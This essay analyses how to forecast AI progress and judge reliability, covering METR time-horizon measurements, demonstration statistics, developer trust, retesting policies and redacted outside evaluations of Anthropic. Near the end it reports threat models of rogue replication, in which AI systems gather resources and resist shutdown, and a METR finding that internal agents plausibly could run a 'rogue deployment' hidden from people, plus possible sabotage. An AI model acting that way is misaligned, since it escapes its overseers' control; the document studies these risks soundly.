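After a year, the accelerating curve is only 1.4 times as high as the steady one, which is less than the systematic error ErnestScribbler considered. By late 2027, METR's time horizon measurements could therefore show a return to a seven-month doubling time, but not a gradual acceleration. To measure either of the faster trends, METR would also need many tasks that take several hundred hours.

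Epoch AI's index is a better test of whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic has spread. The record score was 174 in November 2026. If it rises by 14 points a year, it will reach about 181 in May 2027 and 188 in November 2027. If it rises 1.9 times as fast, it will reach about 187 and 201 on those dates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, Claude Fable 5, extended about 3 points either side, so the May figures would barely separate the two cases, but the November figures should separate them clearly. The result would be more convincing if several companies' models scored near the higher figures.

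A record of 201 would not show whether the pace was still rising. The index would gain about as much between May and November as in the previous six months if progress had moved to a faster but steady rate, and it should gain more if AI were speeding up its own development with each generation. The gains would also have to be compared with companies' spending on computing and agents. If that spending grew more slowly in 2027 and the index still rose faster, Imas and Garicano's explanation would become much harder to defend.

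## What a demonstration or a test score says about later use

Estimates of the pace of AI progress rest mostly on tests, and many people judge AI on even less, such as a recorded demonstration or an hour of trying a system. Both kinds of evidence can lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI, because a system may do something once that it can't do dependably, or fail at something its successor will do easily a few months later.

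### One success and one failure

If an AI agent books a complicated trip without a mistake in front of an audience, the audience learns that an agent can book such a trip, but very little about how often it will. By the usual statistical standard, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, because an agent with a 5% rate would still succeed one time in twenty. One failure is equally weak evidence, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time also fails one attempt in twenty.

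A run of successes is more informative than a single success, but establishing high reliability takes a long run. Five successes in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 50%. Concluding with the same confidence that the rate is above 80% takes 14 in a row. The number rises to 59 for a rate above 95% and to 299 for a rate above 99%.

These numbers apply only if the audience sees every attempt. If a company records 20 attempts by an agent with a 5% success rate, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to publish.

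Even a careful announcement of what a system can do may leave out how often it succeeds without help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same post, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In October, agents completed about a third of such tasks unaided. These statements are compatible because a system that can do a task with help may not do it often or alone. But someone who read only the claim about the research intern could easily have expected an assistant that works for days without supervision.

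Some apparent successes turn out not to be real when someone checks them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 per run to make it faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to succeed, but careful checking showed their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people had spent roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain.

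An agent may fail a test because it lacks a tool, runs out of budget or loses its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol kept losing its earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two settings. A failure is better evidence that an agent lacks an ability if it persists after evaluators have looked for causes like these.

### The case that demonstrations promise too much

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017. He accused the field of a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to human-like intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he repeated his brother Stuart's remark that this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus had good examples, such as the programs of around 1970 that could discuss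 and rearrange coloured blocks in a simulated world. Researchers hoped to extend them to the real world, but the methods did not work outside such small worlds.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and infer too much from failures. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out how badly computers played chess, and two years later he lost a game to one. He insisted that he had only described the programs of the time. The fallacy he warned about is a good reason not to assume that early progress will continue, but forecasters can't use it to tell in advance which first steps will lead further.

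When OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored among the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by organisations, which have to change how they work. A new model can improve AI methods in a day, but product development and adoption may take years.

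Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists five differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work, all of which METR has described itself. A program can score every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake is seldom fatal, and little changes unless the AI changes it. METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 30% is out of date, but the five differences still limit what anyone can infer from a high score.

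Some of Witkin's other objections are weaker. He calculates that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task in its largest set, from people recruited mainly through its staff's contacts, and he argues that hourly pay rewarded them for working slowly. But METR also paid bonuses for success and for finishing first. By the rules he describes, someone on $80 an hour who finished a four-hour task first, in two hours, would have earned $640, as much as a colleague who took six hours. His objection about published answers is stronger, because about a third of the tasks in that set have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

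Kwa and colleagues argued that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can do software work that takes people days or weeks. At a doubling time of seven months, a tenfold error delays that result by about two years. That delay hardly matters to a ten-year forecast, but it is longer than the period a near-term forecast covers.

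In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models, responds to alarm about Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours. His main objection is to the 50% success rate used for that figure. He argues that reliability has always been the main problem with these systems, and that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure it. He adds that success at 16-hour software tasks doesn't mean Mythos can do most other things people do in 16 hours, or even watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

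METR's success curve gives a rough idea of how much reliability costs. The table takes a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the slope used in the worked example near the beginning (β = 0.86). The last column shows how long it would take to reach each success rate on 16-hour tasks if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months:

| Required success rate | Longest task | Wait for 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
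| 80% | about 3 hours | 8 months |
| 95% | 31 minutes | 18 months |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 28 months |

The second row fits METR's result for Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The lower rows are much less certain because, as Marcus notes, there are no data at 95% or 99%, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result at those levels. The last column also assumes that reliability on short tasks improves as fast as success on long ones.

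### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Records of real use suggest that benchmarks can overstate how long a task agents can reliably complete. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates the length of task that agents complete with 80% success, using OpenAI's records of its researchers' work and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. He gets 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from Epoch AI's index are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

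A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents inside OpenAI would reach today's benchmark-based estimate in 18 months. By then that estimate would have grown by the same factor, so everyday work would stay 18 months behind it.

But that calculation holds only if the internal figure grows at the benchmark's rate. A rough reconstruction from OpenAI's March and October success rates suggests that the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only about 1.3 in seven months. At that rate, five doublings would take nearly eight years. The internal 50% horizon, which doubled about every five months, would grow 33-fold in a little over two years. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of success rate than on the exact size of today's gap.

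Part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to the job, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to repair METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own systems, 16 minutes of their time would correspond to between 80 minutes and about five hours for METR's contractors. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a threefold gap. However, the software repairs were a small sample, and nobody has measured the same ratio for OpenAI's research.

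An 80% horizon can also be short for reasons unrelated to task length. If agents fail a quarter of requests at every length, because the request is unclear or they lack access to a system, their success rate can't exceed 75%. They then have no 80% horizon, even if they complete every other task up to a week long. OpenAI's figures are consistent with such effects. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure between August and October. The highest rate among the published categories was 79%, for monitoring training runs.

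This makes Naam's 16 minutes a poor guide to how long an agent can work on a clear request. The figure is more informative about ordinary delegation, because real requests are often unclear and real tools often break. Naam's adjustment removes some of these failures, which helps compare models but makes the result less like what an employer would experience.

The internal success rates also have weaknesses. OpenAI's September analysis used an AI system to classify outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes the success rate too high if agents do worse on tasks that are hard to judge. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the tasks are not a random sample of their work. OpenAI calls its November update a broader but still partial picture.

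### Work that is hard to check

Many jobs include decisions that no program can score. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether someone did the job well. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such work because the developer needs a way to tell which outputs to reward.

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks of this kind that are relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations that METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments worse than people did.

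Press accounts disagree about the first result, and how much it shows would also depend on how many designs the staff saw. Finding no useful designs among ten would rule out success rates above 26%, and finding none among 30 would rule out rates above about 10%. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

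OpenAI's researchers describe a similar limit, though it may be changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that staff who worked on the first training run of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said they came up with the main idea themselves, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Such recollections are weak evidence of where an idea came from, but some of them differ between models released only two months apart.

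### What a success rate is worth

A system can be useful despite a low success rate. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another internal survey, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Yet agents were completing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

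The cost of checking explains much of this. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, an agent succeeds with probability p, and it takes c minutes to write the request and check the result. If the person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected time is:

c + (1 − p) × T

If a person delegates a task to an agent and does it themselves when the agent fails, delegating saves time on average only if requesting and checking the work takes less time than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the person needs to do the task. For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, that limit is 83 minutes. If requesting and checking take 20 minutes, the expected time falls from 180 minutes to 117. If they take 90 minutes, it rises to 187, even though the agent's success rate is the same.

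METR's trials with software developers show how hard it is to notice the difference. In the first, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that they actually took 19% longer with AI. A summary of METR's work, *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, presents that slowdown alongside the exponential growth in time horizons. The two results are compatible because the developers' familiarity with their projects made T small, and having to read and correct the AI's output made c large.

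A follow-up trial began in August 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks for which they wanted to use it. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were likely to be missing. The trials therefore suggest that within a year AI went from slowing developers down to probably speeding them up, but they don't show precisely by how much.

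The first trial carefully measured tools that were soon obsolete, so generalizing from it to late 2026 would have been the same kind of mistake as generalizing from a polished demonstration.

### The case that present abilities say too little

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that people who study what AI can do now usually underestimate what it will do later. He says extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but gives little guidance on tasks where it scores close to zero. Forecasters tend to imagine a better version of the present system applied to similar tasks.

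Several descriptions of what AI can do became outdated as the systems changed. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could set out in rules, just as neural networks were beginning to learn tasks that nobody could write rules for. Later in the decade, some economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, which fitted the systems of the time but not the later ones that write text and programs. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities omits programming, mathematics, question answering, reading comprehension and image generation.

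The same habit can affect economic forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction of the calculation, about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, are exposed to language models, and automation would be profitable for 23% of those, so AI would automate 4.6% of all tasks. If productivity on those tasks rises by 17.6%, the total gain is 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for "LLMs, but better". But the 20% comes from judgements about language models in 2023. If new abilities doubled that share and nothing else changed, the gain would double.

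For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that the abilities are physically possible. He estimates that developers can already match the brain's computing power and, on most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations, and developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30. Erdil treats each tenfold increase from there to 10^45 as equally likely to produce the algorithm. He expects about three of these 15 to 19 increases by 2030, which gives up to a 20% chance of finding it by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can also use more computation to make up for a worse algorithm.

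This method is much too coarse for a near-term forecast. Eighteen months would bring less than one tenfold increase, and therefore a chance of about 5% before any adjustment. The method also concerns human-level AI in general, so it can't be used to predict whether next year's systems will manage payroll or read X-rays. Erdil recommends it for forecasts more than a few years ahead. His historical examples also cover several years each, and a forecaster is likely to miss fewer new abilities over a shorter period. For the next few months, the most useful part of his argument is the warning about scores of zero, which show that a system can't yet do a task but not how much it still has to improve.

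Cotra argues that agents' abilities had been underestimated, citing work they had already done. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) and had moved a very large game to a new platform. These projects would have taken a person weeks or months, far longer than the 12-hour time horizon METR had just measured. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. Cotra thinks agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks.

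She attributes this partly to how large projects are organised. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and most projects that take years consist of shorter ones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a project of any size by dividing it among the others. Because agents are cheap and don't tire of the work, they can write far more documentation than people would be willing to write.

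Cotra doubts that dividing a project into tasks will work completely, because people working on it also need an understanding of the whole that no task list contains. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers to manage without that understanding might itself take two months.

Her examples are also unusual because other browsers and compilers and a working version of the game already existed, so an agent could compare its results with them. A company that asks for a new product has no such reference and has to decide what the product should do. The examples are therefore strong evidence about long tasks with clear tests of success, but much weaker evidence about projects, even short ones, in which the client works out the goal along the way.

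### How people generalize from examples

Naam's comparison and Cotra's examples lead to opposite mistakes only when people apply them to other kinds of work. People often do this because they judge each other the same way. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. This kind of inference is much less reliable for AI. In March 2025, when models could already complete some hour-long software tasks, METR noted that they could not reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work such as assisting an executive remotely.

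Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They showed participants a question and whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements on 79 tasks from the benchmark collections MMLU and BIG-Bench. Participants' ideas about which skills go together were consistent enough that the researchers could predict their judgements with a statistical model.

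The researchers then used these patterns to simulate which questions people would give to different language models, and compared the models' answers. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than simpler ones on the questions people would choose for them, because their good answers had led people to trust them on questions that they then got wrong.

A better system can produce more failures if people give it harder work. Suppose an office gives its old system 100 simple letters a week, and it gets 95 right. A new system gets 99 right, so the impressed staff also give it 50 contracts a week, and it gets 35 of those right. The new system is better at letters, and probably at contracts too, but the office now has 16 bad documents a week instead of five, and the worst of them are contracts.

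The study used short questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so its exact results may not apply to current agents. Its participants also judged from single answers, whereas people who use one system every day learn its weaknesses. But that knowledge becomes less reliable when the system is revised often, because a new version may fail in different places.

### When a demonstration is good evidence

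The value of a demonstration depends first on whether the user needs one success or many. The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* notes that for some tasks, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. A mathematician needs a correct proof only once. A network defender also has reason to worry about an attack that works one time in twenty, because the attacker can try again. In such cases, a single verified success is strong evidence if checking takes little effort compared with the work itself and a failed attempt does little harm.

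A manager who wants an agent to answer customers' letters needs to know how often it will answer correctly, and the best evidence is a sample of the company's own letters that nobody has hand-picked. If the agent handles 35 of 50 letters correctly, its success rate is probably between 57% and 83%. Fifty letters are enough to decide whether a person should keep checking the answers, but far too few to establish 99% reliability. The manager should also count the minutes spent on checking, since the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster or slower.

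The letters that the agent failed are worth keeping, because running them again on each new release, with the same tools and instructions, shows how quickly the failures that matter to this company are disappearing and whether any have come back. If several releases in a row clearly fail the same letter under good conditions, that is useful evidence about the next few months. If the latest release gets one of those letters right once in ten attempts, the manager can no longer assume that the ability is missing, but still has no reason to send the agent's letters without reading them.

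## Relying on a system whose next abilities cannot be foreseen

A manager who checks every letter an AI agent writes isn't relying on it yet. Most organisations eventually want to stop checking, and developers want to release models before they know everything the models can do. Nobody can list the next version's abilities in advance, so both need some other reason to think reliance is safe.

### Reliance, trust and other people's evidence

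The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trust also involves depending on someone's good will, which is why a person we trust can betray us. In these terms, a company relies on an AI model but trusts the developer that promised to test it, so it needs evidence about the developer's motives as well as the model's behaviour.

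Much of that evidence is out of the company's reach. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is normal even in science. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. He concluded that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence themselves, if they have good reason to think somebody else has it. They still need grounds for thinking the other person is competent and honest.

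Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied a similar idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). No person can follow every step of a large simulation, so they argued that its results deserve belief if the process that produces them is usually right. They called this view computational reliabilism. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from tests of the program, checks that small changes don't upset the results, expert judgement, and the method's past successes and failures. For example, a weather service that has compared thousands of a model's old forecasts with the actual weather can rely on the model, even though nobody could work through it by hand.

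A newly revised AI system has no track record of its own, because the earlier successes and failures belong to the previous version. The developer can point to the record of its method for building and testing models, but each release is only one trial of that method, and even a busy developer has made only a few dozen releases.

### What 300 successes show

If an agent answers 300 letters without a mistake, the manager can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 4.9%. With no mistakes in n letters, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 letters. A single mistake among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

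This result holds only for one snapshot and one kind of letter, and only if the trials are independent. Agents tend to succeed or fail consistently at a given task, as METR found with GPT-5, so ten attempts at each of thirty letters are not 300 independent trials. If the agent's result on a letter never varied, the repeated attempts would add no information and the limit would be about 9.5%.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the work. An office that sends 10,000 letters a year could make nearly 100 mistakes, which may be acceptable for appointment reminders but not for instructions for taking medicine.

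### Carrying the result over an update

When the developer replaces the snapshot, the new failure rate can't be higher than the old rate plus the share of letters that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If that share is at most half a percent, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.5%. But the manager has to measure the share. She could do this by running the new version on 300 letters, but that is a complete new test, so having the old result saves her no work.

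The old result helps only if the manager has a reason, before testing, to expect little change. Earlier updates can provide that reason. If 20 updates in a row caused no serious problems and the next is of the same kind, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such updates cause serious problems. This bound is much looser than the 1% limit for letters, and the next update may not be of the same kind if the developer has changed its training method.

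A compromise is to give old trials less weight than new ones. If the manager counts each old success as half a new one, the 300 old successes count as 150, and 150 new successes bring the total back to 300. The manager has to choose the weight by judging how much the system has changed, before seeing any results from the new version.

Safety assessments involve the same kind of judgement. In a 2025 risk report that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that its conclusions also applied to future models within a specified scope. A defined scope lets people check whether a new model falls inside it, but that check can miss abilities that nobody thought to test. A new version might pass the test on all 300 letters and also be able to break into the office's payment system, which the test would not reveal.

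### Predictability as a design aim

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that developers should prioritize making a system's successes and failures easier to foresee over improving its performance.

A buyer might prefer a system that fails more often if its failures are predictable. Suppose an office has 1,000 letters to answer. One system fails on 10% of them, but only on letters about insurance claims. Staff write those 100 letters by hand at 15 minutes each, which takes 25 hours. Another system fails on only 5%, but with no pattern, so staff have to check all 1,000 letters at three minutes each and rewrite 50 at 15 minutes each, which takes 62.5 hours.

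*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did worse on questions that people find harder, so difficulty was some guide to where they would fail. But as developers made the models larger and trained them further, most of the improvement came on hard questions, and mistakes on easy ones remained. Users therefore had no level of difficulty below which they could safely stop checking. The newer models also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers, which people frequently failed to notice.

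The study used models that are now old, but later models show signs of the same pattern. In November 2025 METR noted that agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. OpenAI's agents also seem to have improved more on long research tasks than on short ones during 2026. Neither comparison repeats the *Nature* experiment, because neither measures how difficult people find each task.

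### Retesting and safety margins

Developers can't test a model continuously, so they need rules for when to test again. In 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective training computation and every three months. The time limit mattered because post-training and better scaffolds can improve a model with very little extra computation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the three-month limit with one of six months' worth of these improvements. It also asked staff to forecast informally whether further work would change the test results before the next round.

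Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies more on periodic risk reports, which cover more than a single new model. The policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research can now be met through a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that one way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

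Expectations are included because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But outsiders can't score the forecast in the November filing because, as Zinner points out, it doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

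Another approach is to leave a safety margin by acting well before a system reaches a dangerous level. The size of the margin depends on how long it takes to test a model and prepare safeguards, and on how fast models improve. The table shows how many times shorter than the dangerous time horizon the measured horizon must be when preparations start:

| Time needed | Doubling time of 7 months | Doubling time of 3.6 months | Doubling time of 1.8 months |
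|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | about 100 times |

A company that tests every three months and needs six months to prepare should use the middle row. If it assumes a doubling time of seven months and the real figure is 3.6 months, its margin is less than half as large as it should be. Setting a margin therefore still requires a forecast, but only of an upper limit on the rate of progress, not of which new abilities will appear.

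Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter define levels for each serious risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. The code also calls for a safety margin and for lighter tests between full evaluations.

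Staged release can reveal rare failures that tests would probably miss. If a system fails badly once in 100,000 uses, a test with 300 trials has only a 0.3% chance of finding the problem, but a limited release with 100,000 uses has a 63% chance. Anthropic warns in a filing, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". A limited release works best for failures that users notice and report. It is much less likely to reveal what criminals would do with the system, because developers try to keep them out of the early group.

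### How METR's forecasts turned out

Outside evaluators offer another substitute for a full prediction, and METR has gone further than most by making claims about near-future models as well as existing ones. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR concluded that further "incremental" development was very unlikely to lead to two dangers without a dramatic break in the trend. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and keep others from shutting them down.

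METR defined incremental development as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this was somewhat circular, because nobody can tell whether a future model fits the definition until someone has measured it. The next model METR examined for OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, fit the definition, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes compared with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes.

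For that model, METR made a forecast for April 2026. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and plausible horizons for the new one, then extended each growth rate into the future. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using equally good models internally. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would put this upper limit below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger.

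OpenAI's models seem to have stayed within the limit, at least at first. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 6.5 hours, according to the news site AIgazine. That is about half the limit, although less than half of the six months had passed and METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. METR's forecast did not cover Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. METR put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, so a government that had used the forecast to plan for the whole industry would have assumed too low a limit.

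METR's claim about research speed probably held too. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's *Featured Research* mentions reasons to think that estimate is too high. The result is far below tenfold, though not all of the workers were AI researchers.

The forecast about rogue replication is harder to score. On 19 May 2026, exactly six months after its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. A rogue deployment requires much less than rogue replication because the agents don't have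 to obtain and defend their own resources in the outside world. The forecast can therefore be correct even though a related danger became plausible within the same six months. METR had warned in November that there might be other routes to serious harm, such as sabotage inside AI companies, that its report did not fully cover.

These results are reasonably good but are weak evidence that METR's method works. A well-made 97.5% limit should fail only once in 40 times, so staying below it once proves little. METR also made its forecasts on the condition that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation would break the trend. If OpenAI had released a model with a 30-hour horizon in March, METR could have said that the condition had failed, not the forecast. METR noted that it had been making projections for only about eight months.

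The evaluation also depended on information METR could not check. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR assumed that such statements were true. The model changed during the two-week evaluation. METR received one version on 4 November and another on 7 November, then learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected its results. It collected most of the published results after that and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

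### Judges whose evidence is withheld

METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 clearly illustrates the dependence Hardwig described. The full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic's redactions leave the public to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR says it could also freely share its most general conclusions about risk. The public version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and Zinner notes that METR had to leave out forecasts for future models, among other things.

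Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was causing the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

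McCandlish's safety argument is plausible, since a careless competitor could use a recipe for faster progress. But the company would have a commercial reason to hide the same details even if they posed no danger, and readers can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction.

A disagreement about an earlier document shows how outside review can add to what a company tells the public. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in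 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold by then. Without METR's access, the public would have known only Anthropic's claim that the factor was below two.

METR's researchers did not all agree on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of those involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by July. According to thezvi, Cotra, who read her colleagues' full-year findings in the autumn, thought it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it by then. Anthropic's determination of 10 November supports her view but doesn't independently confirm it, because METR and Anthropic worked largely from the same data.

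Readers who can't examine an evaluator's evidence can still look at its past conduct. METR has criticised companies that give it access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, although METR accepted the conclusion in light of later information. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies supply the access and computing credits it needs, so a serious quarrel with them could make its work much harder. A second evaluator with the same access would help, as would publishing the redacted evidence a year or two later, when it would be less useful to competitors.

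### The case for holding systems back

Some people think that if developers can't foresee what a system will be able to do, they should slow down until they can. This argument is most convincing for irreversible harms, because waiting to see how a system behaves in use isn't an acceptable test for them. To be 95% confident that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million trials without one, including trials of the unusual situations in which it might occur.

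Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Slowing down would make existing precautions more effective. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, a margin that now gives nine months' warning would give eighteen.

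Anthropic has not slowed down on its own. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's first filing that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence, and its competitors may continue at the same speed.

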